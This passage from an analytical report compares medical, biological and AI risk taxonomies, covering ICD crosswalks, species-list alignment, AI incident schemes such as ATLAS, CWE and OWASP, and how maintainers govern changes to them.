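| No map | The other system has no acceptable counterpart | ICD-10-CM has codes for taking too little of an antidepressant, and ICD-9-CM has none |
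| Combination | One code needs several codes on the other side | "Severe sepsis with septic shock" becomes "severe sepsis" and "septic shock" |

AI crosswalks would also need the combination flag. A category such as "data leak through prompt injection" describes both a harm and a technique, so a scheme that separates the two would need two codes for it.

The approximate flag is less informative than a set relation, because it doesn't show which code is broader or whether the two overlap. It also applies to most matches, 85% of those from old to new and 95% of those from new to old, according to *ICD-10-CM Crosswalks in the primary care setting*.

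Converting a code to another taxonomy and back can lose detail. In *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*, from the US health department (HHS), the new code for a laceration of the right renal artery converts to the old code "injury to renal artery". The file for the other direction converts that old code to "unspecified injury of unspecified renal artery". The patient's record loses the side of the body and the type of wound. This loss was unavoidable because the old code never contained those details.

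The General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs) between ICD-9 and ICD-10 list the reasonable options for each code, and the user chooses among them according to the purpose. CDC therefore warns that the GEMs "are not crosswalks", by which it means one-to-one tables. A clerk who has the medical record should code it again. An analyst who has only the old codes needs a consistent rule for picking one option, and should publish that rule.

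Codes with identical titles can cover different things. ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM both have a code called "other specified bacterial diseases", but HHS flags the match as approximate because ICD-9-CM has a separate code for rhinoscleroma, a rare infection of the nose, and ICD-10-CM puts it under "other". HHS compares what it calls the complete meaning of each code, which includes the notes and every index entry that points to it. What belongs in a residual category depends on the other categories in the scheme, so "other" in one AI scheme will almost never match "other" in another.

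Boyd and colleagues (2013) used 24,008 diagnoses billed to the public insurer Medicaid in Illinois to study the links between ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes. They sorted the patterns of links into five groups, which *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* lists as identical codes, one code splitting into several, several merging into one, no counterpart, and "convoluted". In the convoluted group, old codes lead to several new ones, which lead back to different old ones, so neither set converts cleanly to the other. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* reports that 36% were convoluted overall. A similar study of procedure codes found 55%.

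Becker's ASC Review reports that the share was 5% in haematology and 60% in obstetrics and injuries. The share is high in obstetrics because ICD-9-CM recorded whether the patient gave birth during that stay, while ICD-10-CM records the trimester. A woman in her third trimester may or may not have given birth, so nearly every old code overlaps several new ones. HHS limited the number of options with a rule of thumb that links "unspecified" codes only to each other, though it admitted that their meanings are not equivalent.

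Several AI schemes are related in the same way as the two obstetrics chapters. Almost any technical failure in GMF can lead to almost any harm in CSET's framework, so even a careful crosswalk between the two would consist mostly of overlaps. Crosswalks are more promising between schemes that divide their subject by the same principle, such as OWASP's list for language models and ATLAS, which both classify security problems.

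The next ICD revision will need the same work. *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision* counts 24,792 ICD-10-CM codes with a single match in ICD-11, 3,453 with several and 927 with none. A single match may still be broader or narrower than the original code, so these counts don't show how many records would keep their exact meaning after conversion.

### Aligning lists of species

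Biologists have had to build crosswalks for names that stay the same while the groups they refer to change. Walter Berendsohn proposed the "according to" citation for species names in 1995, and Nico Franz and Robert Peet (2009) worked on a vocabulary for linking the groups that these citations identify.

Franz, Pier and colleagues applied the method to all primates in two editions of the reference work *Mammal Species of the World*, from 1993 and 2005. The earlier edition has 317 groups, from species up to the whole order, and the later one has 483. Experts supplied 402 links with set relations. A reasoning program then worked out the relation between every group in one edition and every group in the other, for a total of 153,111 relations.

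The program could infer so many links from so few because a genus consists of its species, and species in the same genus don't overlap. For instance, the 1993 edition's grey mouse lemur contains three species of the 2005 edition. Once an expert has linked the species, the program can infer that the two editions' versions of the mouse lemur genus overlap, since they share some species and each also has species the other lacks. In this small example, the program inferred 44 links from an expert's nine.

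Franz and colleagues found that nearly one in three names did not reliably refer to the same group in both editions, even though the same author wrote them only 12 years apart. The links depend on expert judgement, however, and Franz and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might produce a different alignment. The method would also need changes to work for AI incidents, because it relies on categories that don't overlap within a scheme, and many AI schemes allow an incident to have several categories.

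Rees and colleagues avoid most of the expert work by comparing examples. Their program uses type specimens, the reference specimens that fix species names. It looks for specimens that both lists classify, and if the same ones fall under a species in each list, it proposes that the two species are the same. The program took under 30 seconds to align the 6,759 species in the Mammal Diversity Database with the 6,082 mammals in the Catalogue of Life. It found 6,129 relations between species, of which 5,175 were "same", 832 were one species containing the other, and 122 were overlaps. Rees and colleagues did not measure how often the program was right, but in preliminary tests on successive versions of the Mammal Diversity Database, its results agreed with the editors' own change reports.

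The deermouse *Peromyscus maniculatus* is known to biologists as a carrier of hantavirus. The Catalogue of Life lists it as one widespread species, while the Mammal Diversity Database divides it into four. Under the newer division, *P. maniculatus* lives only in the eastern United States, and the mouse in the south-west, where a major hantavirus outbreak occurred in the 1990s, is *P. sonoriensis*. A researcher who matched records by name alone would connect the outbreak to the wrong animal.

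Analysts could also use coded incidents to build crosswalks between AI taxonomies, by checking which categories from the schemes in the AI Incident Database are often assigned to the same incidents. Rees and colleagues show what such evidence can prove. Three correctly coded incidents can prove that two categories partly overlap, if one incident fits both categories, one fits only the first, and one fits only the second. But no number of incidents can prove that the categories are the same, because the next incident might fit only one of them. If two categories share no incidents, they may be disjoint, or the collection may be too small to include an incident that fits both.

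### Crosswalks between AI schemes

IBM has gone furthest in adopting a standard format for crosswalks. Bagehorn and colleagues store the links between the AI Risk Atlas and other taxonomies as SSSOM files. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair et al., 2026) describes the software built around those files. The software includes nine taxonomies, among them lists from OWASP, NIST and MIT, as well as AIR 2024, according to IBM's *Concepts*.

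The format has not made every link precise. The atlas's page on hallucination, as Bagehorn and colleagues reproduce it, lists two "related risks", NIST's "confabulation" and OWASP's "overreliance". Confabulation is nearly a synonym for hallucination, while overreliance means trusting a model's output too much. People can also rely too much on a biased answer, and a hallucination that everybody spots involves no overreliance. A reader of the page can't tell that the first link is nearly "same" and the second is closer to cause and effect. The page does name version 1.1 of OWASP's list, which matters because the code LLM09 meant "overreliance" in that version and "misinformation" in the 2025 one.

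IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings*, a guide to adding links, has a sample SSSOM record. The record includes the relation type, author and date, and shows that a person made the link, but it has no reviewer, confidence or source version. Some identifiers contain a version, such as "ailuminate-v1.0" for a safety benchmark. The identifier for MIT's repository does not, so a link to 4.2 would be ambiguous, because MIT has used that number for two subdomains. IBM could fix the sample by filling in the SSSOM fields for the missing items.

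Vejsbjerg and colleagues say that their system unifies the taxonomies through a common ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. The ontology mainly defines what a risk, a control or a benchmark is, and does not supply a shared list of risks that could serve as a hub. The script in IBM's guide compares a new taxonomy with each of the others in turn, which means up to 36 crosswalks for nine taxonomies.

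The ontology builds on the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) and the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV). Golpayegani and colleagues developed AIRO to describe AI uses and their risks, and a companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), to supply hierarchies of more specific terms. They have since merged both into DPV, which a W3C community group maintains by consensus. A maintainer could link a scheme to these vocabularies, but they are not crosswalks between existing schemes. Their documentation covers sources well, naming the articles of the AI Act and the dated editions of the ISO standards that Golpayegani and colleagues used. It relies on the group's agreement for review, which is harder to trace for a single term than a named reviewer would be.

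Golpayegani and colleagues also note that the format of some taxonomies makes them hard to link. IBM and Eticas publish theirs in machine-readable form, but MIT provides a spreadsheet, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks, like many academic ones, exists as text in a document. A crosswalk needs stable reference points, which headings in a PDF don't reliably provide.

NIST publishes a list of crosswalks for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Most link the framework to standards or national guidelines, so they compare recommended practices rather than categories of incident. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, outside organisations submit most of them, and a listing does not mean that NIST endorses the linked resource. NIST staff check that each submission represents the framework accurately, isn't an advertisement, and links to something free. The list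 gives each crosswalk's provider and usually a date, and it keeps a superseded crosswalk from January 2023 beside its August 2025 revision.

Microsoft's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, shows the limits of that check. The file that NIST hosts has two columns and doesn't list relation types or a reviewer. It links the framework to the final draft of the standard rather than the version ISO published in 2023. Final drafts usually change little, so most links probably still hold.

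Some labels in the file also don't match their codes. B.3.2 is labelled "AI roles and responsibilities" in some rows and "Management review inputs" in another, where the code is probably right because the row concerns roles and responsibilities. B.2.2 is usually labelled "AI policy" but once "Customers", and it is hard to tell whether the code or the label is wrong there. These errors are on the ISO side, which NIST's staff don't undertake to check. A second reader or a simple program would catch such mistakes.

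| Crosswalk | Relation type | Releases | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's sample SSSOM record | Yes | Only where an identifier contains one | No |
| IBM's page on hallucination | No, only "related" | For OWASP but not for NIST | No |
| Microsoft's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Final draft for ISO, none for NIST's framework | No |
| GEMs | Equivalent or approximate | Yes | Government agencies, no named person |
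| Rees and colleagues' mammal alignment | Yes, all five | Yes | No, a program made it |

With any of the three AI examples, an analyst would need to go back to the definitions to convert incident records safely. The examples are still useful for finding related material, and IBM and NIST mostly present them for that purpose.

### Links that language models propose

Comparing definitions is slow, and linking AIR 2024 to IBM's atlas would involve 314 × 67 = 21,038 pairs, so it makes sense to have software find the likely matches. IBM's guide offers two methods. One converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for descriptions whose numbers are close. The other asks a language model whether two risks might be related. IBM labels both methods experimental and calls human verification "essential". The guide gives no accuracy figures for either method.

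Both methods find similar categories, but similarity doesn't establish a set relation. The sample risks in IBM's guide include "violent crimes" and "nonviolent crimes". Their descriptions would probably share many words, and a model could reasonably call them related, but no crime belongs to both. To produce links an analyst could use to convert records, a model would have to read the full definitions and choose among the five set relations. The guide's example also sets the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 0.7, so two runs on the same lists may propose different links.

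The share of correct decisions is a misleading measure of such methods' accuracy when few pairs deserve a link. Suppose that 60 of the 1,608 pairs between MIT's subdomains and IBM's risks deserve one. A program that proposed no links would be right about 1,548 pairs, or 96%. Evaluations are more useful if they report precision (the share of proposed links that are correct) and recall (the share of correct links that the program found) separately for each relation type.

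The test also needs a reliable set of correct answers, which is hard to get. In the primary care study, investigators compared manual coding in both ICD systems with the GEMs. The GEMs reproduced the manual coding for 85.2% of diagnoses from old to new and 90.4% from new to old. Differences in how coders interpreted a diagnosis explained 11% to 13% of the mismatches, and subtle differences in the hierarchies explained about half. Since trained coders and an official crosswalk can disagree this often, a model that differs from a single expert is not necessarily wrong. At least two people should therefore judge the test pairs independently.

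A human reviewer who sees only the links a program proposes can reject the bad ones, which improves precision. Recall doesn't improve, because the reviewer can't see the links the program missed. The reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of the pairs the program left out.

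## Local extensions that stay compatible

Countries, industries and companies often need finer categories than a shared taxonomy offers. They don't need to write a crosswalk if each local category fits entirely within one shared category, as when a hospital splits MIT's privacy category (2.1) into leaks of diagnoses and leaks of addresses.

### Rules for adding detail

Five rules keep an extension comparable with its parent, the taxonomy it extends.

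1. Add new categories only below existing ones.
2. Never change what an existing category covers.
3. Mark local identifiers so that nobody mistakes them for the parent's.
4. Give every local category one shared category to count under.
5. State which release of the parent the extension builds on.

If the hospital broke the first rule by putting a new category, "medical confidentiality", beside 2.1, coders would move cases to it. The hospital's figure for 2.1 would then fall even though its systems leaked as much as before. A category for something truly new can still follow the rule by going below the parent's residual category, "other", if the parent has one. Other users will then find those cases where they would have put them.

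Local identifiers such as 2.1.1 and 2.1.2 would look like MIT's own, and MIT might later issue a 2.1.1 that means something else. A code such as "HOSP-2.1-a" can't collide with MIT's codes and still shows the parent category.

Adding up local counts can overstate the total for a shared category, because one incident can have several labels. Suppose 40 incidents leaked diagnoses, 25 leaked addresses, 10 of these leaked both, and 5 more leaked something else. The three local counts add up to 70, but there were only 60 incidents, so the hospital has to count each incident once. It also needs a local "other" category for the last five, or its total for 2.1 would be 55.

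### National versions of the ICD

Many hospitals found WHO's ICD-10 too coarse for clinical records and billing, so several countries wrote their own versions. According to the article *ICD-11*, these versions differ too much for adequate international comparison. *Exploring the differences in ICD and hospital morbidity data collection features* lists versions from Australia, the United States, Canada, Germany and Korea, and notes that significant differences arose despite WHO's attempts to regulate them.

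CDC's *International Classification of Diseases, (ICD-10-CM/PCS) Transition* explains that WHO authorized the US version, ICD-10-CM. CDC describes its extra detail as lying at the sixth and seventh characters of a code, but asthma codes differ from the fourth character on. At that character, WHO divides asthma by type, such as allergic, and the US version divides it by severity. Shortening a US asthma code therefore gives the international category only at three characters, J45, and US and international figures can't be compared below that level.

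Sometimes codes aren't comparable even at the three-character level. Fung, Pickett and colleagues (2023) point out in *A practical strategy to use the ICD-11 for morbidity coding* that ICD-10-CM has no E14, WHO's code for unspecified diabetes. American coders put those cases under type 2 diabetes, E11, so the US category is broader than the international one of the same name. The United States uses WHO's list for causes of death, so a patient whose records mention only "diabetes" counts as type 2 in hospital statistics and as unspecified in death statistics. An analyst can get round this by comparing the US figure for E11 with the sum of E11 and E14 elsewhere.

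ICD-10-CM also has a category that WHO's ICD-10 lacks, K68, for disorders of the retroperitoneum (the space behind the abdominal lining). Nothing in the code marks it as a US addition. Other countries must be counting these cases under other categories, so at least one of those categories is a little smaller in US data.

ICD-10 had no codes for deaths from terrorism, so after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US National Center for Health Statistics created \*U01, \*U02 and \*U03. The asterisk shows that the codes are not part of ICD-10. The centre counts \*U01 and \*U02 in its homicide total and \*U03 in its suicide total, so both totals stay comparable with those of other countries. The asterisk is a weak point, because software that strips punctuation makes a local code look like one of WHO's.

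Germany's version, ICD-10-GM, keeps E14 and adds a fifth character to the diabetes codes to show, among other things, whether the disease is out of control. A foreign analyst can ignore that character and lose nothing. Germany also records the side of the body in a separate field, while the US version often puts it in the code. But ICD-10-GM also drops detail from the international list. It has a single code for all intentional self-harm, which WHO divides by method (X60 to X84), so a comparison of methods can't include German hospitals.

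In *A case for the introduction of the ICD-11 in Germany*, Stausberg, Bartkowski and colleagues (2026) describe Germany's current version of the ICD as optimized for billing. They want Germany to adopt ICD-11 without optimizing it for billing again, and to keep information that isn't part of a diagnosis outside the classification. A similar separation seems right for AI taxonomies. A company's customer number, or the team that handled an incident, belongs in another field of the record, not in the category.

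### Adding detail by combining codes

ICD-11 lets countries add detail without writing new categories. A coder starts with a stem code, which can be used alone, and attaches extension codes, which can't. Extension codes begin with X and follow an ampersand. MC41 is tinnitus and XK9J is "bilateral", so MC41&XK9J means tinnitus in both ears. Anyone who doesn't need to know which ear is affected can drop the ampersand and everything after it. A slash joins two stem codes, as in DA25.Z/ME24.A2, an oesophageal ulcer with bleeding.

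Fung and colleagues tested whether this could replace a US version of ICD-11. They took 909 codes that American hospitals and doctors use often and 816 codes for digestive diseases, and tried to express each exactly in ICD-11. They started with the options that need the least work and are least likely to drift from the international list, and tried others only when those failed.

| How ICD-11 could express the US code | Codes | Cumulative share |
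|---|---|---|
| An existing stem code | 607 | 35.2% |
| An existing Foundation entry with no code of its own | 195 | 46.5% |
| A combination of existing codes | 740 | 89.4% |
| A combination that needs a new extension code | 122 | 96.5% |
| A new stem code | 61 | 100% |

Combining codes can avoid the need for many new categories. ICD-10-CM has separate codes for long-term use of anticoagulants, insulin and aspirin. ICD-11 would need one new stem code for long-term use of a medicine, and coders could add the drug with an existing code.

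Fung and colleagues call their results a best case. If a country's software could not handle combinations, coverage would fall from 96.5% to 46.5%. Two coders may also describe the same patient with different combinations. WHO's coding tool limits this with rules about which codes can be combined, but Fung and colleagues went beyond those rules whenever a combination made clinical sense, so their higher coverage comes with some loss of consistency.

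An AI scheme could use the same method. OWASP wrote a second list for agents, so analysts now have to work out how its risks relate to those on the list for language models. Adding an extension code for "the system was an agent" to the existing code for prompt injection would have kept all prompt injection attacks in one total and still let readers separate out those on agents. It would not have been enough for risks that only agents have, such as an agent going rogue.

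### MIT's three additional harms

MIT's AI incident tracker uses a language model to rate incidents from the AI Incident Database for 13 types of harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* identifies ten as based on CSET's framework and three as MIT's additions: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or can find out), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. It also links to CSET's original report, so readers can tell which categories are local and where the others came from.

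MIT put the three new categories beside the ten old ones, not below them. New categories at the same level normally take events from the old ones, but the risk is smaller here because the tracker rates every incident for every type of harm. If a chatbot encourages a suicide, the incident can count as both physical and psychological harm, so the new category takes nothing from the old one. The ten may still not match CSET's. If CSET's annotators had been putting some psychological harm under physical health, MIT's category for physical harm is now narrower than CSET's.

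An analyst could group the added categories under CSET's top-level division into tangible and intangible harm. Psychological and epistemic harm would mostly count as intangible. Child sexual exploitation and abuse doesn't fit wholly under either, since it could include both the physical abuse of a child and a generated image, but splitting the category in two would solve this. The analyst would also need each incident's individual ratings, because an incident with three kinds of intangible harm should count once. Before counting, the analyst would have to remove ratings of "negligible", because MIT also gives that rating to incidents with no reported harm of that type.

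### A taxonomy for agents at work

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) describes its list of workplace risks from AI agents as an extension of an earlier taxonomy. That taxonomy comes from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), which sorted 499 reported incidents by harm.

La Malfa and colleagues had a language model write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when agents take on or assist with particular job tasks. They added 222 real workplace incidents and 11 documented failures of agents. They matched each case to the closest category in the parent taxonomy and set aside those that didn't fit. Groups of these cases became new sub-categories if they belonged within an existing category, and new top-level categories if they didn't.

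This is a sensible way to find gaps, but the result is not an extension in the sense used here, which only adds to its parent. The version of the parent that La Malfa and colleagues tested has 12 categories and 48 sub-categories, while their own taxonomy has 15 and 44. Since theirs has fewer sub-categories, they must have merged or dropped some. Several top-level names are also gone, including "Autonomy", the most frequent category of harm in Li and colleagues' incidents.

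The basis for the categories also changed. Li and colleagues separated harms from failure modes, the faults or uses that led to them, and treated hallucination as a failure mode. The workplace list mixes the two, with consequences such as "Financial Losses" next to faults such as "Erroneous Actions", so an agent that misreads an invoice and pays the wrong supplier fits both categories. Anyone comparing workplace incidents with Li and colleagues' figures would have to recode the incidents first.

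La Malfa and colleagues had a reason to depart from the parent list. When 26 workers classified 130 scenarios under both lists, they rated the new one slightly easier to use, at 5.75 against 5.46 on a seven-point scale, and found a fitting category for 127 scenarios, against 125 with the old list. These gains are small for the loss of comparability. The new list is better described as a fork, and linking each of its 44 sub-categories to the parent would recover part of what was lost.

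### ATLAS and its parent

ATLAS took most of its first tactics from ATT&CK, and MITRE (2021) named the source release, version 9, in the notes. The prefix "AML." marks ATLAS codes as local. A program that drops the prefix changes AML.TA0005, which is Execution, into TA0005, which is Stealth in ATT&CK.

The July 2026 ATLAS data file has 16 tactics, 14 of which link to ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, have no counterpart there, so an analyst who groups ATLAS records by ATT&CK tactic has to report records under these two separately. Unlike the 2021 notes, the links don't include the ATT&CK release. They contain only a code and a web address.

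As of that July release, MITRE had not applied the April split of Defense Evasion to ATLAS, and none of ATLAS's tactics linked to Defense Impairment. Most ATLAS records will still roll up to ATT&CK correctly, because ATLAS's version of Defense Evasion is about avoiding detection. But coders could classify an attack that switches off an AI-based malware detector differently. A coder using ATLAS could reasonably choose Impact, which covers interrupting AI systems, and the link would place the record under ATT&CK's Impact tactic, while a coder working directly in ATT&CK would probably choose Defense Impairment.

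### Entries in CWE or a separate AI list

A body that finds a new kind of AI weakness can propose it for an established catalogue or start a new list. MITRE has added several AI weaknesses to its existing CWE catalogue. CWE-1426, added in 2024, covers products that use a generative model without properly checking its output. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside input in a way that the model can't distinguish from the developer's instructions. CWE-1434, added in 2025, covers unsafe model settings, such as a temperature that makes answers too random.

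CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection, sits below CWE-77, command injection, so a count of command injection flaws can include prompt injection without a crosswalk. The new entries also have permanent numbers, follow CWE's rules for retiring entries, and are available to its many users.

The drawback is that CWE covers only flaws in products, so it leaves out much of what goes wrong with AI, such as a doctor trusting a correct but irrelevant answer. AI's role can also be lost under older entries. When a chatbot's answer contains code and a customer's browser runs it, CWE already classes that as cross-site scripting (CWE-79). That label makes the case comparable with thousands of others but doesn't show that a language model wrote the script. Recording CWE-1426 as well would show it.

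Separate lists can cover risks such as overreliance and excessive agency, and their maintainers can reorganise them whenever the technology changes. However, their categories don't last as long and don't count towards any broader category. OWASP's older Top 10, for web applications, avoids much of this problem by listing the CWE entries in each category, 33 of them for "Injection" in the 2021 edition. Readers can therefore see which entries moved when the categories changed. If the list for language models did the same, and marked the risks that have no CWE entry, its maintainers could still reorganise it freely and MITRE could see what CWE lacks.

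### What a growing "other" shows

A residual category keeps totals complete and measures how well a scheme fits. If "other" grows from 5% to 15% of incidents while coding practice stays the same, incidents are occurring that fit none of the scheme's named categories.

The signal is clear only if the scheme separates two kinds of residual. In ICD-11, codes ending in Y usually mean "other specified", where the coder knew what was wrong but found no category for it. Codes ending in Z mean "unspecified", where the record lacked the detail. A rise in "other specified" cases points to a gap in the scheme, while a rise in unspecified cases points to poor reports, which new categories won't fix. Fung and colleagues list several US codes that would need new stem codes, and the nearest existing match for each is an "other specified" code. For example, the closest match for an order not to resuscitate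 is QB0Y, the code for other specified circumstances influencing an episode of care.

A small residual category does not prove that a scheme fits, because coders may use a vague category as if it were "other". In the test by La Malfa and colleagues, workers also classified the 130 scenarios under MIT's domain taxonomy and could answer "no good fit". They did so for no more than five scenarios, but 52% of their answers went to a single category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". Many of those scenarios concerned errors by agents at work, which the category covers only in general terms. Maintainers should watch the largest categories as well as the residual ones.

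Local additions show more precisely what a taxonomy is missing, because someone has already defined it. La Malfa and colleagues compared their categories with ten established classifications and found no equivalent for "Operational Failures" in eight of them or for "Strategic Failures" in seven. These gaps are a reason to look at real incidents before adding categories, since a language model generated most of the study's scenarios and their frequencies don't indicate how often such failures happen.

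### Taking an extension back into the parent

When several users have added the same category, the parent's maintainer can adopt it, subject to any approval the scheme requires. The maintainer gives the category a new identifier and leaves the local codes unchanged. Each local maintainer then revokes its code, names the new one as the replacement and records the release in which the change took effect. If the local and new definitions match, software can update the old local records. Somebody has to reread the parent's own old records, but a local code below "other" saves some of this work by showing which cases to move.

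ICD-11 did this on a large scale. According to the article *ICD-11*, the Foundation includes every category in the main national modifications of ICD-10, and the chapter on injuries draws on them. But Fung and colleagues found an exact entry for fewer than half of the US codes they tested, which suggests that not every category has its own entry. For many of the others, a coder probably has to combine several entries. Even so, the United States would have to add far less to ICD-11 than it added to ICD-10.

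An extension can be merged back into its parent taxonomy only while someone maintains the parent. WHO no longer updates ICD-10, so anything Germany now adds to its version stays only there until the country switches to ICD-11.

For AI, MITRE is in the best position to do this, because it maintains ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE. Cunningham and Dotter report that in 2026 ATLAS made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques. In October MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK. Where one of these describes the same behaviour as an ATLAS technique, that behaviour now has a code in each catalogue, and an analyst who adds the catalogues' totals will count some attacks twice. A link from each such ATLAS technique to its new counterpart, with the ATT&CK release, would prevent that.

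## Who decides what a taxonomy contains

A local category enters a shared taxonomy only if the people who control the taxonomy accept it. WHO consults committees from dozens of countries, MITRE leaves the decision to a staff team, and OWASP polls hundreds of practitioners. The procedure affects comparability because, if approval takes two years, coders spend those two years putting the new category's cases in other categories.

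### How WHO changes the ICD

Anyone can open an account on WHO's online platform and propose a change to ICD-11, such as a new disease, a deletion or a move within the hierarchy. Stanfill (2023), who sits on two of WHO's advisory groups, told a US health statistics committee that separate scientific and statistical committees help WHO check whether a change is sound and useful. About 300 people from some 70 countries take part in the wider network, which had processed 17,300 proposals by then.

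WHO publishes small changes to ICD-11 every year but saves those that would shift the statistics, such as new code categories, for a release every five years. A jump in the figures between those five-yearly releases is therefore unlikely to come from the classification. The rules for coding deaths and illnesses change only every ten years, according to *Learn more about ICD-11 with additional resources* from the Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI). Five years would be a very long wait in AI security, where ATLAS nearly tripled its list of techniques between October 2021 and November 2025.

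A dispute over chronic fatigue syndrome shows how changes to ICD-11 are ordinarily decided. ICD-11 lists the syndrome, with myalgic encephalomyelitis and postviral fatigue syndrome, among diseases of the nervous system. In November 2017 Tarun Dua, a WHO medical officer, proposed moving all three to the chapter on symptoms, and two outsiders wrote a formal response. WHO rejected the move a little over a year later, with a brief rationale and the support of both committees, as Dx Revision Watch's *Update on the status of the classification of PVFS, ME and CFS* (2018) recounts. The site, which follows ICD revisions independently, also found two rival proposals and more than 1,300 others in the queue.

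A person whose proposal is rejected can submit another, but WHO expects it to contain something new. In Dx Revision Watch's *Status of ICD-11 processed proposals* (2019), one submitter objects to the name "bodily distress disorder" because researchers already use "bodily distress syndrome" for a different group of patients. WHO answered that its committees had discussed the matter extensively and that there was "no new scientific evidence". The reply was odd because clinical evidence would hardly settle a complaint that two names are confusingly similar.

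Reviewing everything this way takes a lot of expert time. Stanfill reports that the scientific committee made recommendations on 56 proposals in 2023, twice its earlier pace. Even at that pace, WHO must handle most proposals without the committee. The *ICD-11 Stakeholder Update* (2024) from AIHW, Australia's health statistics institute, described work on clearer approval rules for the statistical committee, whose workload was still growing.

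WHO also lets each country decide when to switch to a new version of the ICD. Its member states adopted ICD-11 in 2019, but WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* allows countries to keep using ICD-10 for as long as they need to.

### Emergency codes

In an emergency, WHO can add a disease code within weeks. It declared the new coronavirus an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and its classification committee met the next day. By 20 February WHO had established an ICD-10 code, U07.1, according to CDC's 2020 announcement of the American version. The code's first title was "2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease". WHO renamed the disease COVID-19 on 11 February and kept the code.

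WHO could move this fast because it had codes ready in advance. ICD-10 reserves U00 to U49 for WHO, and some of these codes are empty entries with titles such as "Emergency use of U07.8". According to a note in the NHS's *Chapter XXII Codes for special purposes*, a British online copy of the chapter, electronic systems may not have a brand-new code when an emergency starts, but they already contain these, so WHO only has to announce what one of them means.

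In March WHO added U07.2 for patients whom doctors diagnosed without a positive laboratory test. WHO's *Addition of code for Suspected COVID-19* (2020) lists the addition as a major change for immediate use, which overrode the normal timetable. It also adds notes to the codes for SARS and for unspecified coronavirus infection so that coders would not file COVID-19 there. According to WHO's *Emergency use ICD codes for COVID-19 disease outbreak* (2024), WHO activated further codes as member states asked for them, after consulting its network.

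National adoption took longer. The United States first planned to start using U07.1 on 1 October, with its next regular update. It moved the start to 1 April after WHO declared a pandemic and the president declared a national emergency, as Revenue Cycle Advisor's *ICD-10 committee* (2020) reported. American hospitals still had to use other codes for the first two months.

An AI taxonomy could copy the empty entries with very little effort. If MIT had reserved an empty entry in each domain, databases could have started coding incidents between AI agents on the day MIT announced the new category, without changing their software.

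### MITRE and the cost of a single funder

A proposal for a new CWE entry begins with a web form. CWE's *External Submissions Review Phases* divides what follows into 18 phases. The CWE Team, which works at MITRE, checks the idea and discusses problems with the submitter in a public tracker. If the team accepts the idea, it asks for more than ten further fields, including code examples and ways to prevent the flaw. The entry gets its number only in phase 13. MITRE publishes three or four versions of CWE a year, so an uncontroversial entry might take a few months.

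The team alone accepts or rejects entries, and the 18 phases include no appeal. This helps consistency, since the same people apply the same standard to every entry. Outsiders can advise. Community members set up CWE's AI working group to find AI weaknesses that the catalogue covers badly, and in October 2025 MITRE announced an advisory council for ATT&CK, according to Cybersecurity Help. Sponsors also have some influence. CWE's guidance allows a minor change to get high priority when sponsors or the community take an active interest in it, though this affects the order of work more than the content.

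The main sponsor is the US government, and its funding nearly lapsed in April 2025. MITRE also runs Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives a public number to each flaw in a product. On 15 April, a letter became public in which MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned CVE's board that the contract for CVE and related programmes, including CWE, would expire the next day. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that funds the work, extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment.

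Existing CVE numbers would have survived a shutdown, and several hundred organisations could have kept assigning new ones from blocks they already held. But only MITRE had the authority to allocate new blocks and settle disputes over duplicates. Similarly, anyone may copy CWE's text, but only MITRE can assign new CWE numbers.

Two other numbering systems attracted attention around that time. Luxembourg's CIRCL launched GCVE, in which each participating authority has its own prefix and assigns numbers without asking a central body. GCVE gives all existing CVE numbers the prefix 0, so software can convert them by rule. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. The scare made that database better known, but a 2022 EU directive had already required it.

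Alternatives to CVE date back to at least 2016, when *Distributed Weakness Filing System Enhances CVE Disclosures* (Kerner, 2016) described a community supplement for a programme that was struggling with the volume of bugs. Each additional numbering authority makes total failure of the system less likely, but makes it more likely that two authorities will number the same flaw, and someone then has to match the records. The April episode is strong evidence against depending on one budget, but much weaker evidence against having one maintainer. Keeping one editor and finding several funders would protect the system with less work.

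### Biology: rules for names, and sometimes for groups

Botanists can ask for an exception to the rule that a name follows its type specimen. They publish a proposal in a journal, and a specialist committee considers it, followed by a general committee. The International Botanical Congress, which normally meets every six years, has the final vote.

The best-known case is *Acacia*. By the early 2000s, botanists had good evidence that this genus should be split into several. Its type was an African and Asian species, so under the normal rule the name would have stayed with a group of about 160 species. Roughly 1,000 species, most of them Australian, would have become *Racosperma*. In 2003 the Australian botanists Tony Orchard and Bruce Maslin proposed replacing the type with an Australian species, mainly because far fewer names would then change. The committees agreed. At the Vienna congress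 in 2005, about 55% of the votes went against their recommendation, but it stood because overturning it required 60%.

The Australian wattles therefore kept the name *Acacia*, and Africa's acacias became *Vachellia* and *Senegalia*. Opponents disputed the procedure until the next congress, in Melbourne in 2011, upheld the result. Many people in Africa still use *Acacia* for the savanna trees.

Counting species was a reasonable way to limit disruption, though it ignored how many people used each name. The case also shows that a maintainer's decision can disadvantage some users even when it concerns only names, and that a voting threshold can decide the outcome. Every old record that says "*Acacia*" without a source now needs a check, as it would have if the other side had won.

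The codes do not specify which populations form a species, so they allow rival lists. Ornithologists had several world checklists, and the number of bird species in a country depended on which one an analyst used. In June 2025, after about four years of reviewing the cases where the lists disagreed, a working group under the International Ornithologists' Union published AviList, which has 11,131 species. No law required the merger, but the maintainers of the rival lists took part, and their users had complained for years about converting between them.

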